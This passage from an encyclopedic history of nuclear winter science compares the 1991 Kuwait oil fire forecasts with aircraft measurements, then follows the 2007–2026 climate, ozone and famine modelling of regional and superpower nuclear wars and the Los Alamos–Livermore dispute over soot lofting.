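Sagan appeared on the ABC programme *Nightline* on 22 January. As quoted in the magazine Discover (1992), he expected effects "very similar" to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, and he thought crop failures were "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for a significant part of the Northern Hemisphere. He gave his reasons eight days later in the *Los Angeles Times* article *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991). The soot would loft itself, and westerly winds would carry it over South Asia and perhaps across 20 to 40 percent of the hemisphere. A single freezing night could destroy the Asian rice crop. Sagan admitted he could not be certain, but he thought the danger likely enough that both sides should change their war plans.

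Turco had calculated the effects with his nuclear winter methods, although the fires would produce less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war. He found that smoke might rise to the upper troposphere and cool the Middle East by up to 3°C on average. The smoke layer would be too thin to see over the rest of the hemisphere. The main worry was the monsoon. The Tibetan plateau heats up in summer and the air above it rises, drawing in moist ocean air that drops its rain over Asia. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a degree or so, the rains might fail.

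John Birks believed the climate would suffer significantly only if the Iraqis lit 300 to 500 wells, according to *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire* (Roylance, 1991). These would burn 2 million barrels a day and put a million tonnes of soot into the air within a month, after which rain would remove soot as fast as the fires added it. His former co-author Crutzen expected more, predicting that a hundred days of burning could spread smoke over half of the Northern Hemisphere (Against the Current, 1991).

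Other forecasters were less alarmed. *Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (2010) reports that Singer, who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, said the smoke would rise about 900 metres and rain would remove it after three to five days. Richard Small expected most of it to stay below about 3 kilometres. Larry Flak, a drilling engineer quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* report *'Nuclear Winter' Fears Unfounded*, thought at most 1 to 2 million barrels a day would burn, with little effect on the environment.

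### What the aircraft measured

Retreating Iraqi troops damaged 749 wells, storage tanks and refineries and set 610 of them alight. Firefighters put out the last one on 6 November. Two American research aircraft flew through the smoke between 16 May and 12 June. Hobbs and Radke reported the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992).

| Quantity | Forecasts | Measurements |
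|---|---|---|
| Oil burned per day | Flak: 1–2 million barrels; Birks: 2 million | about 4.6 million barrels |
| Soot per day | Birks: about 33,000 tonnes | about 3,400 tonnes |
| Height of smoke | Singer: 0.9 km; Small: mostly below 3 km; Turco: upper troposphere | never above 6 km, usually well below |
| Time in the air | Singer: 3–5 days; Birks: about a month | days |
| Cooling near the fires | Turco: up to 3°C on average | about 4°C in Bahrain in May |
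| Wider effects | Sagan: possible famine in South Asia | small beyond the Gulf, insignificant worldwide |

Near the fires, the smoke had much the effect Sagan had expected. It absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, and Bahrain, about 400 kilometres from Kuwait, had its coldest May in 35 years. But the monsoon did not fail, and Thomas Sullivan of Livermore suspected that smoke particles had seeded clouds and increased the rain in some places, though his evidence came from a simulation.

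More oil burned than any forecaster in the table had expected, so a shortage of fires cannot explain their errors. The amount of soot in the air levels off at the daily output multiplied by the number of days an average particle stays up. Birks's million tonnes corresponds to an output of 33,000 tonnes a day and a lifetime of 30 days. The measured output and a lifetime of five days, the top of Singer's range, give 17,000 tonnes, about a sixtieth as much. Birks's estimate was ten times too high for the output and about six times too high for the lifetime. Even if winds had spread those 17,000 tonnes over a fifth of the Northern Hemisphere, they would have blocked less than 0.2 percent of the direct sunlight.

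Singer was right about how long the smoke would last but greatly underestimated how high it would rise. Small expected about 16,000 tonnes of soot a day, nearly five times the measured amount, but he still foresaw no serious effect because his estimate of the smoke's height was roughly right.

### What an oil fire can show about a burning city

Measurements of the Kuwait fires tested only some steps in the nuclear winter argument. The clearest result concerned the amount of soot. In their 1990 revision, the TTAPS group had assumed that burning petroleum turns about 6 percent of its mass into soot and that petroleum would supply about 34 percent of all the soot in a nuclear war. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes. They thought wartime fires would be more like burning pools of spilled oil, and two such pools in Kuwait gave 1.6 and 2.8 percent. Using those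 two values would lower the TTAPS estimate of total soot by about a fifth to a quarter, which is too little to prevent severe cooling after a superpower war.

The smoke was also paler than scientists expected from burning oil, partly because the wells threw up salty water along with the oil. Some plumes were white and consisted mostly of salt. The Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) gave this as the reason the smoke did not loft itself, but that explanation is incomplete. The combined plume scattered 50 to 60 percent of the light it intercepted and absorbed the rest, whereas recent nuclear winter calculations had assumed that city smoke would scatter 60 to 65 percent. By that measure, the Kuwaiti smoke was slightly darker than the modeled smoke. Near noon the sun heated it at a rate of about 25°C a day, and Hobbs and Radke saw some self-lofting.

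They blamed the smoke's low ceiling mainly on weak fires and on layers of stable air over the Gulf, which made the smoke spread sideways. Each well sent up its own plume, and the plumes merged only after drifting some distance, whereas a firestorm would concentrate the heat. On the fuel figures Toon, Robock and Turco later used, a fire of Hiroshima's size in a dense city district would burn about 1.4 million tonnes of material on 13 square kilometres, most of it within hours. Kuwait's hundreds of fires burned roughly 600,000 tonnes of oil a day. Oil gives off more than twice as much heat per tonne as wood, so the city fire would release in hours, from one place, about as much heat as all of Kuwait's fires released in a day.

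This difference protects the nuclear winter theory only if cities burn as firestorms. Muench and colleagues had thought most modern cities would burn less fiercely, and smoke from such fires would start at heights more like those in Kuwait. It would then have to rise by self-lofting, which the Los Alamos simulations had already suggested works poorly for as little as 5 teragrams of smoke. Kuwait's fires produced less than 1 teragram of soot in total, so the smoke's failure to reach the stratosphere fits those simulations well. Turco should have been more doubtful that so little smoke would rise so far.

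Rain also removed the smoke faster than expected. Many of the particles were coated with sulphur compounds and salt, which attract water, so cloud droplets formed on them easily. The salt came from the oil wells, and smoke from burning cities would contain much less of it, but the fires showed that soot does not always repel water. They could not show how long soot would last in the stratosphere, because almost none got there.

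### The cost of the forecast

Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) quotes him as writing that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared." The same article concludes that the fires had falsified the TTAPS scenario. The Dallas Morning News drew the better conclusion in 1992, that the result did not disprove the theory. Too little smoke reached the stratosphere to test its effects there, though the result can show that the forecasters were overconfident that smoke would rise that high. They had made the same assumption about self-lofting for both the oil fires and nuclear winter.

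Turco blamed television, telling Discover that in a sound-bite the "contingencies get dropped out" and only a single prediction is left. He had a point, since he was more careful elsewhere. In *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*, a *Los Angeles Times* report of 24 February, he said that fires lasting only weeks would have little effect. But Sagan had room for contingencies in his newspaper article, and he still called the danger to the food of hundreds of millions of people likely enough to alter a war. The warning was defensible, because Iraq would have lost little by leaving the wells alone. Sagan's mistake was to present as probable an outcome that British and German modellers did not find.

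The damage to scientists' credibility extended beyond nuclear winter. Discover asked whether people should still listen when "apocalyptic weathermen" warned of global warming, and concluded that they should. Singer has cited Kuwait ever since as evidence that nuclear winter was "politics disguised as science," as he put it for the Independent Institute.

### Why the research stopped

Scouras and colleagues counted the main scientific studies and a selection of policy papers on nuclear winter. The number peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year by 1987 and was close to zero from 1994 to 2006. They found only eleven complete scientific studies from the Cold War years after Crutzen and Birks, by just over 25 researchers. In the last of these, in 1991, Steven Ghan simulated land cooling of 10 to 20°C and found the oceans still up to 5°C colder twenty months after the smoke went up, results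 that gave no reason to stop the research. Sagan and Turco warned in 1993 that the remaining arsenals were still dangerous and that new nuclear states might have less warning of an attack and more temptation to strike first.

Sponsorship also shifted away from governments. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Australian government all paid for studies, whereas foundations and campaign groups paid for much of the work after 2007. This shows that governments became less interested, but not when or by how much, because Scouras and colleagues list the sponsors of published studies and not the sums they spent.

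They offer four explanations and give most weight to the end of the Cold War. A huge nuclear war no longer seemed likely, both arsenals were shrinking, and after September 2001 terrorism and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq occupied the Pentagon. This explains the silence after 1993 well, but not the earlier drop in publications, which had already happened by 1987, when the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads. It is also a poor excuse for the lack of research in later years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but nobody published a climate simulation of a war between them until nine years later.

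Their second explanation is that nobody could agree on a remedy. The only sure protection was to eliminate most of the world's nuclear weapons, which every nuclear state would have had to accept. Officials also worried that sparing cities might weaken deterrence. These objections were just as strong in 1984, when governments were paying for research, so they cannot alone explain the loss of interest. They may have reduced support gradually, since an agency that has ruled out every remedy has less reason to keep funding research on the problem.

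Uncertainty explains the loss of interest even less well. Scouras and colleagues point out that many scientific questions remain uncertain after decades of work, and that uncertainty about nuclear winter was convenient for people who disliked its implications. Climate modellers had made good progress during the 1980s. The amount of fuel and soot remained in dispute, but agencies could have paid for surveys of cities and measurements of large fires. Computers became far more powerful during the 1990s, yet nobody used them to repeat the old simulations.

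The mixture of science and politics gave officials another reason to ignore nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues think people's positions on nuclear winter closely follow their positions on nuclear weapons, though Rathjens and the Livermore modellers were important exceptions. They also note that most of the scientists stayed out of politics. Sagan's campaign probably made the subject less attractive to cautious officials, but it had also helped create the demand for research.

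Of any single factor, the end of the Cold War still best explains why the last few papers stopped appearing. The field was fragile because it was small, made up of a few dozen people who had other specialities and could return to them as soon as the grants ended. The Kuwait oil fires are not among the four explanations, and the dates suggest that they only confirmed doubts officials already had.

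### From nuclear winter to global warming

Some of the people who argued about nuclear winter later argued about global warming. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the connection to the George C. Marshall Institute, which the physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile defence programme. Sagan had threatened that programme by arguing that even a modest nuclear exchange could ruin the climate. Oreskes and Conway write that the programme's supporters responded by "first attacking Sagan himself, and then attacking science generally" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine). The institute pressed broadcasters to balance critical programmes with its own views, and later used the same method against climate science. *From nuclear winter to climate change* (Oreskes, 2015) describes the dispute as a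 case of the political use of scientific dissent. The historian Jill Lepore agrees, but also blames Sagan, whose haste she thinks harmed environmental science in the long run.

The overlap of people and methods is well established, and Singer took part in both disputes. But the overlap probably did not depend on nuclear winter. Reagan had announced missile defence before Sagan's campaign began, and 6,500 scientists eventually pledged to oppose it, so its supporters would have had reason to organise anyway. People who doubted nuclear winter also did not generally go on to doubt warming. Stephen Schneider, who did as much as anyone to lower the TTAPS estimates, was a leading advocate of action on greenhouse gases. Singer says the connection was scientific, because his analysis of nuclear winter taught him things that were useful in his later work on warming. That may be true, but it does not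 answer the charge about the institute.

Climate science also gained from the episode. According to the American Institute of Physics, nuclear winter and the evidence about the dinosaurs both showed how fragile the atmosphere is, and each reinforced the other. Dörries has traced research on the stratosphere back to the hydrogen bomb tests that began in 1952, and has argued elsewhere that the nuclear winter debate helped shape later research on human-caused climate change. The smoke modelling of the 1980s supports this argument, because climate models need the same methods to predict the effects of volcanoes and industrial haze.

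## New climate models and regional wars, 2007–2026

Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007, when Toon and Turco of the TTAPS group joined Alan Robock, Georgiy Stenchikov and others to study it with a modern climate model. Unlike researchers in the 1980s, they found that the soot would stay in the air for years, and that a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 small bombs would produce enough of it to cool the whole planet. Most later work on ozone, crops and famine starts from similar assumptions about how much soot a war would produce and how high in the atmosphere it would start.

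### Simulating ten years instead of forty days

The three-dimensional models of the 1980s did not extend high enough or run long enough to track smoke fully. According to a comparison by Robock and colleagues, Thompson's 1985 model reached an altitude of 20 kilometres and ran for 20 days, while the Los Alamos model reached 32 kilometres and ran for 40 days. Smoke could not rise past the top of either model, and the runs ended long before it would have come down.

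The 2007 group used ModelE, a NASA climate model with 23 layers of air reaching to 80 kilometres. They coupled it to a 13-layer ocean model that included currents and sea ice, which nobody had done before in simulating a nuclear war. The ocean largely determines how fast the climate cools and how long it takes to recover. In these simulations, self-lofting carried the soot to the upper stratosphere, far above any rain.

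The group had already tested ModelE on volcanic eruptions. The model kept volcanic particles in the stratosphere for roughly a year, about as long as observers had measured. The eruptions were a good test of the model's winds but revealed little about self-lofting, because volcanic particles absorb little sunlight. Forest fires provided better evidence, since aircraft and satellites had found their smoke deep in the stratosphere. Stenchikov and others also simulated individual plumes in finer detail. In these simulations, plumes like those from Kuwait's oil wells became too diluted to rise that far, but much larger plumes from burning cities kept rising.

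### From a population map to 5 teragrams

Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, estimated the soot from a war between two countries with small nuclear arsenals. In their scenario, each side exploded 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The total of 1.5 Mt was about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals, yet they calculated that such a war between India and Pakistan would kill about 21 million people directly. They estimated that Pakistan had only 52 weapons and India 85, so Pakistan would have had to deliver nearly its whole arsenal. In reply to this objection, they argued that new nuclear states tend to keep building weapons.

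They used a map of population density to target the 50 most crowded spots in each country that were at least 6 kilometres apart, so several bombs could fall on one large city. For each bomb they used the figures that Toon, Robock and Turco repeated in 2008: 13 square kilometres burned, 11 tonnes of fuel per resident and 16 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel.

The figure of 11 tonnes of fuel per person was based on data from rich countries. In 1990 the TTAPS group had added up the wood, petroleum products, plastics and asphalt in the developed world around 1980 and divided the total by its population. Richard Small's survey of American buildings gave between 9 and 17 tonnes per person, depending on how many people lived in the areas he counted. Toon and his co-workers had no such surveys for India or Pakistan. They thought poorer countries might have a third to a half as much fuel per person,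 based on car ownership, rubbish and other rough indicators, but did not apply this reduction in their main calculation.

The first row below gives their published results. The other rows apply simple reductions to them.

| Assumption | India | Pakistan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tonnes of fuel per person, all of it burns | 3.7 Tg | 2.9 Tg | 6.6 Tg |
| Half as much fuel per person | 1.8 Tg | 1.5 Tg | 3.3 Tg |
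| A third as much fuel per person | 1.2 Tg | 1.0 Tg | 2.2 Tg |
| Half as much fuel, and half of it burns | 0.9 Tg | 0.7 Tg | 1.6 Tg |

Toon and colleagues estimated that a regional nuclear war would produce 1 to 5 Tg of soot, and the climate modellers used the top of that range as their standard case. They acknowledged this and wrote that their assumptions about how much fuel would burn and how much soot would remain after rain were upper limits.

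The fuel figure for India works out at 350 kilograms per square metre of ground, which looks high. The TTAPS group assumed 100 for inner cities in its 1983 baseline. Indian office buildings hold about 19 kilograms per square metre of floor, according to a survey that Toon and his co-workers cite, so a district would need 18-storey offices covering all of its ground to reach 350 kilograms from offices alone. Homes, shops, vehicles and fuel stores would add to the total, and estimates for the parts of Hamburg that burned in 1943 run from 120 to 470 kilograms. But the comparison suggests that the true figure for India is probably lower.

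The choice of targets also raised the estimate. Martin's objection to the targets in the 100 Mt case of 1983 applies here too. Pakistan might use its first weapons against an advancing Indian army, where there is much less to burn. But both arsenals have grown since 2007, and Aaj TV's *Pakistan-India nuclear war to plunge the world into a major food crisis* (2025) reports a later estimate of 16 to 37 Tg, depending on the number and yield of the weapons. Modellers at Los Alamos have challenged even the 5 Tg figure, mainly because they expect much less soot to reach the stratosphere.

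Evidence from the Second World War cannot settle the matter, because no instruments of the time could have detected the small amount of smoke its city fires might have put into the stratosphere. Toon and his co-workers calculated that the fires in Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki might together have put about 5 percent as much smoke there as their hypothetical war.

### What 5 teragrams did to the climate

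In their model, Robock and colleagues released 5 Tg of soot over the Indian subcontinent on 15 May, at heights of roughly 9 to 14 kilometres. They ran three ten-year simulations and compared the average with a 30-year run without soot. The world cooled by about 1.25°C for several years and was still 0.5°C colder after a decade. Rain and snow decreased by about 10 percent worldwide, and the Asian summer monsoon weakened a good deal more.

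Temperatures on land changed by more than the 1.25°C average. In the first summer after the simulated war, the main grain regions of North America and Eurasia were several degrees colder than normal, while northern Eurasia had milder winters because the heated stratosphere altered the winds. SCOPE had linked summer cooling of about this size to the starvation of perhaps a billion people, but ModelE produced it from a war far smaller than any SCOPE had considered.

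The result depends on how high the soot starts. When the group released the same 5 Tg a kilometre or two above the ground, rain removed about half of it within 15 days, and the rest still rose into the stratosphere. In the Los Alamos simulation of 1986, only 7 percent of 5 Tg remained after 40 days. The two simulations used different models, and their smoke differed in latitude, height and darkness. Releasing 1 Tg instead of 5 Tg had about a fifth of the effect on temperature and rain, so an error in the soot estimate would cause a nearly proportional error in the forecast.

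### The superpower war again

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov also used ModelE to simulate a war between the United States and Russia. They assumed 150 Tg of smoke, rather than making a new estimate, because that was near the middle of the range the TTAPS group had published in 1990. They thought using all the world's weapons would produce about that much, and added a 50 Tg case for a war that used a third of them. A year later Toon and colleagues separately estimated that 4,400 explosions totalling 440 Mt would produce 180 Tg of smoke and kill or injure 770 million people.

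| Soot | Greatest loss of sunlight at the surface (watts per square metre) | Cooling, world average | Loss of rain and snow | Time for the soot to fall to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 15 | 1.25°C | about 10% | 6 years |
| 50 Tg | about 50 | under 4°C | about 22% | 5.5 years |
| 150 Tg | 100 | 7–8°C | 45% | 4.6 years |

The simulated cooling from 150 Tg of soot was greater than at the depth of the last ice age, when the world was about 5°C colder than now. Summers cooled by more than 20°C in much of North America and by more than 30°C in much of Eurasia. The temperature fell below freezing every night for more than a year at a point in Iowa, and for more than two years at a point in Ukraine. Tripling the soot from 50 to 150 Tg only about doubled the effects.

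These temperatures are closer to the TTAPS forecast of 1983 than to the "nuclear autumn" of 1986, partly because the smoke started higher in the atmosphere. Thompson and Schneider had started much of theirs lower down, where rain could wash it out. Robock and his co-workers put all of theirs in the upper troposphere, and conceded that a lower start or paler smoke would make the 150 Tg case more like the 50 Tg one. But even the 50 Tg case produced ice-age temperatures. The soot also stayed up long enough for the oceans to cool, an effect the models of the 1980s could not simulate.

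In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated the 150 Tg case in a second model, developed at NCAR in Colorado. It had finer detail, ozone chemistry and soot particles that could grow by sticking together. The larger particles fell out faster, yet the cooling in the first few years was somewhat greater than in ModelE, and much of the Northern Hemisphere again froze in summer. The agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of ModelE produced the result. Neither simulation tested whether a war would produce 150 Tg of soot, since both began with that amount already high in the air.

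### Ozone loss by another route

Soot renewed fears for the ozone layer that had eased as warheads got smaller. Hiroshima-size bombs make too little nitric oxide to do significant damage, but soot heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. The heated air also rises, drawing up ozone-poor air from below.

In 2008 Toon, Michael Mills and others calculated that the India–Pakistan war would open an ozone hole over nearly the whole world for at least a decade (*Regional nuclear conflict would create near-global ozone hole, says CU-Boulder study*, 2008). In *Multi-Decadal Global Cooling and Unprecedented Ozone Loss Following a Regional Nuclear Conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues used a model that combined chemistry, ocean, sea ice and land, and found ozone losses of 20 to 50 percent over populated areas. In their simulation, the soot took 8.7 years to fall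 to 37 percent of its original amount, longer than in any earlier study, and killing frosts shortened growing seasons by 10 to 40 days a year for five years.

Newer studies add substances other than soot. Modern cities contain many plastics and flame retardants made with chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone. In *Nuclear War In a World Brimming With Plastic*, Yook and Solomon (2025) examined how these substances and the organic matter in smoke would affect the ozone layer. Reactions on the surface of smoke particles can turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. At a meeting in February 2026, Yook, Solomon and Stone presented *Wintertime Stratospheric Circulation Response to Smoke Injection from a Regional Nuclear Conflict*, which showed that the simulated India–Pakistan war opened an ozone hole over the Arctic when the smoke was 70 percent soot and 30 percent organic matter.

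In May 2026, Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal presented a comparison of two simulated nuclear wars at a meeting in Vienna. In *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026) simulated the release of soot and organic matter over seven days at the same heights as Robock's group had used. The smoke warmed parts of the stratosphere by more than 50°C and stayed up for more than four years. An India–Pakistan war with 5 Tg of soot destroyed about 12 percent of the world's ozone, roughly as much as a war between the United States and Russia with 16 Tg. The abstract therefore supports similar damage from the smaller war, not the greater damage stated in the title. Each teragram of soot from the Indian subcontinent still destroyed about three times as much ozone, probably in large part because the stronger sun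 there lofted the smoke higher.

The 12 percent is a world total, so it can't be compared directly with the losses Mills calculated over populated areas. Zhuo's group and Mills's both found serious ozone loss, but they used versions of the same family of models, so their findings are less independent than they look.

The latitude of a nuclear war also affects the weather that follows. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026), Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues simulated a war between Russia and Ukraine and compared it with the India–Pakistan case. The heated stratosphere shifted the tropical rain belt 2 to 6 degrees south, which would delay the climate's recovery and move rain away from people who depend on it.

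### Counting the hungry

Jonas Jägermeyr and others ran several crop models for the 5 Tg case in 2020 and found that world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12 percent in the first year, more than in any recorded drought or volcanic eruption. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University modeled maize production under six amounts of soot, from 5 Tg to about 165 Tg, and included damage from ultraviolet light, according to Firstpost. In the worst case, cold and darkness would cut production by about 80 percent, and ultraviolet light would raise the loss to 87 percent.

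In *Nature Food* in August 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her co-workers extended the research from harvests to the food available to people. They fed the results of climate simulations with 5 to 150 Tg of soot into models of crops and fisheries, added livestock, and calculated how many calories each country would have. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports that the world's calories would fall by 7 percent with 5 Tg of soot, by up to 50 percent with 47 Tg, and by 90 percent after a war between the United States and Russia.

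The number of deaths depends on further assumptions, which Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, set out for the 150 Tg case:

- International food trade stops.
- People eat their stored food within months and waste nothing.
- They eat half of all livestock in the first year and half of the crops that would have fed the animals.
- Each country gives enough food for normal activity to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest, whom the researchers count as starving.

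On this basis, Xia's group estimated that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. The India-Pakistan estimate is for a war with heavier attacks than those in the 2007 studies. With 5 Tg of soot, the estimate was about 255 million deaths. Responsible Statecraft (2022) points out that the study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The same share of today's 8 billion people would be about 6 billion, the figure that Robock, Xia and Mian now give.

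Some of these assumptions are too optimistic. Every country would waste some food and ration imperfectly, and the models leave out fallout, ultraviolet light and the loss of fertiliser, fuel and transport. The assumption about trade is too pessimistic. A 7 percent loss of calories need not starve anyone if countries with spare grain sell it and farmers feed less of it to animals. The death toll from a small war therefore depends mostly on what governments do, and a toll of 255 million would require trade to be handled very badly. That could happen, since exporters often ban sales when food is short. After a 90 percent loss, trade could not make up the shortfall because there would be hardly any food to sell.

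Another objection is that people would find new things to eat. Researchers who study "resilient foods" propose hardy crops, seaweed, simple greenhouses, sugar made from wood fibre and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. In their models, these could prevent much of the famine, even at 150 Tg, if countries expanded production quickly. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* sets out balanced diets of such foods for the 150 Tg case, but its calculations depend on how far industry, energy and trade would keep working, which is uncertain.

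The objection is sound, because Xia's group estimated what would happen without such adaptation and did not show that adaptation would fail. But it is stronger for a war in South Asia, which would leave most of the world's industry intact, than for a war between the United States and Russia, which would kill many of the engineers and destroy many of the power stations and ports that the plan needs. Almost nobody has built this capacity in advance, and a country that began after the war would have only a few months of stored food.

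### Self-assured destruction

Robock and Toon drew a strategic lesson from how long the soot would last. They renamed the danger behind self-deterrence "self-assured destruction" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2012, a play on the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction".

The new simulations made the case for nuclear winter stronger than in the 1980s. SCOPE had assumed one year without harvests, which a country with large grain stores might survive. The ModelE results suggested many bad years in a row. The season of the attack may still matter. The 150 Tg run began in May, and the weaker winter sun at northern latitudes would loft less smoke. Robock's group could claim year-round lofting only for wars in the subtropics.

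Robock and Toon's argument applies less well to smaller wars. An attack that produced 5 Tg of soot would hurt farmers in the attacking country, but a government that believed it was about to lose a war might accept colder summers and a weaker monsoon. The argument is also weaker for an attack on remote silos than for one on cities, as is Sagan's argument about first strikes.

In 2007 Robock, Oman and Stenchikov urged the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals at once to the size of the British, French and Chinese ones, then a few hundred weapons each. They argued that this would preserve deterrence and greatly reduce the chance of nuclear winter. It would certainly rule out the 150 Tg scenario, but like Sagan's proposal, theirs would leave enough weapons that a war could still severely disrupt the climate. On their own group's figures, 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on crowded cities could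 cause a worse climate shock than any in recorded history, and most American and Russian warheads are several times more powerful. They acknowledged that only complete disarmament would remove the danger.

### Foundations and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

The US National Science Foundation paid for the 2007 simulations, but private donors later took over much of the cost. The largest grant, about $3 million for research led by Robock and Toon, came in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that supports work on global catastrophes. The grant helped pay for Coupe's simulations and Xia's famine study. Robock, Xia and Mian complain that the main federal agencies, including those that fund climate change research, now offer no money for the subject. They say that some nuclear strategists oppose attention to the humanitarian effects because it might suggest that the United States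 would hesitate to use its nuclear weapons.

Private funding kept the research going but left most of it to one circle of scientists at Rutgers and the University of Colorado, several of whom also campaign for disarmament. A sceptic could reasonably want results from outside that circle, and groups in Zurich, Livermore, Exeter and Montreal have now produced some. Robock, Xia and Mian say that other groups have found similar effects from similar amounts of soot, though their list includes the 2014 study by Mills, which Toon and Robock helped to write. The outside results make the predicted climate response more credible, but they do much less to confirm how much soot a war would produce.

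Campaigners took up the regional studies quickly. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a doctors' organisation that had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, published reports on "nuclear famine", including one to accompany Xia's study. It had also founded the campaign that pressed for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the United Nations adopted in 2017. The treaty's preamble names food security, the environment and health among the reasons for a ban. In the Rutgers University release *Even a nuclear conflict between new nuclear states would decimate crop production*, Robock urged the nine nuclear-armed states to sign.

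The India–Pakistan case suited this campaign better than the superpower case had, because it gave governments in Africa and Latin America a direct interest in a war between two distant countries and did not depend on the two largest arsenals. A hundred countries had joined the treaty by August 2026, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons had. The famine studies are a good reason for countries without nuclear weapons to demand a say in nuclear policy, but they do not show that a ban would work, because the treaty binds only the countries that join it.

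## The dispute over how much soot reaches the stratosphere, 2018–2026

Most of the climate simulations published since 2007 started with the soot already in the air, usually 9 kilometres or more above the ground. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fire itself and concluded that very little soot would rise high enough to affect the climate significantly. Scouras and colleagues reviewed the studies published up to 2020 and found that most of the recent ones predicted global effects from even a small nuclear war, with the Los Alamos study as the exception.

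### A fire in Atlanta

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues started from Toon and Robock's scenario of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs. They simulated the fireball with one model and the burning city with another, then put the smoke into a global climate model at the heights it had reached. When they instead gave the climate model the usual 5 Tg of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, temperature and rainfall changed about as much as in the earlier studies, so the two sides agree on the effects of soot at that height. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares the two groups' work, attributes their opposite conclusions to differences in the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

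The Los Alamos team modelled its city on satellite images of part of Atlanta, around the East Lake country club. Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues (2020), in *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires*, put the fuel in this simulation at about 9 kilograms per square metre over the whole area and only 1.4 in the target area. The TTAPS group had assumed 100 for inner cities, and the 5 Tg estimate implies about 350 for India's most crowded districts. The simulated air was dry and stable, and the fire ran for 40 minutes.

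A hundred such fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, close to the usual 5 Tg only because Reisner's team counted every kilogram of burned fuel as a kilogram of soot to get an upper limit. Toon's group assumed 16 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel. At that rate, the same fires would have produced only about 0.06 Tg. Each fire burned roughly 37,000 tonnes of fuel, about a hundredth of what Toon's figures imply for an average fire in the same war.

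Nearly all the soot stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. In one run, about 6 percent rose higher, according to an outside estimate. The climate model then produced much less cooling than earlier studies had found. Statistically significant effects on world temperature ended within five years, and the changes were greatest in the high Arctic. Because the team had assumed such a large amount of soot, its conclusion depends almost entirely on how high the soot rose.

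### Objections and a reply

In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the team had simulated a fire in a suburb instead of a city, with too little fuel and too much wind for a firestorm. They also said the simulation left out the heat that clouds release as they form and ended too early.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner's team said the simulated wind near the ground had been only 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm. The team agreed that no firestorm had formed, but thought one unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. It defended the simulation's 40-minute length by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere leaves the fire early. It accepted that more research was needed on the heat from clouds.

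The team also simulated fires with more fuel. Experience from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs more than about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre. At 726 kilograms per square metre, a firestorm formed in the model, with inward and upward winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but the share of soot reaching the stratosphere was still small.

At high fuel loads, only about a tenth of the material burned in the simulated time, so the result cannot establish that 40 minutes is long enough. It would have been strong evidence if the fire had run its course. The simulated fires also still lacked the heat from clouds, which later turned out to be the most serious omission.

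### Livermore's two kinds of city

At Livermore, Wagman and colleagues (2020) studied the same 100-bomb war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*. They simulated the plumes with a weather model that included moisture, passed the soot to a different climate model, and varied the amount of fuel. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and had no effect on the global average climate. With 160 kilograms, and 100 simultaneous fires resembling the great wartime firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. ZME Science reports cooling of 1 to 1.5°C for dense cities, a range that includes the 1.25°C Robock's group found in 2007.

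A weapons laboratory had thus obtained both answers, depending on how intensely the cities burned. But its plume model did not account for rain removing soot from the rising smoke, so the result for dense cities is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, whereas earlier simulations had given 8 to 15. The most likely reason is that climate models differ in how they simulate soot clumping together and mixing with the organic matter in smoke, and heavier particles fall sooner. Wagman's group found that uncertainty about the smoke's composition and about how to represent the particles made the size of the cooling very uncertain too.

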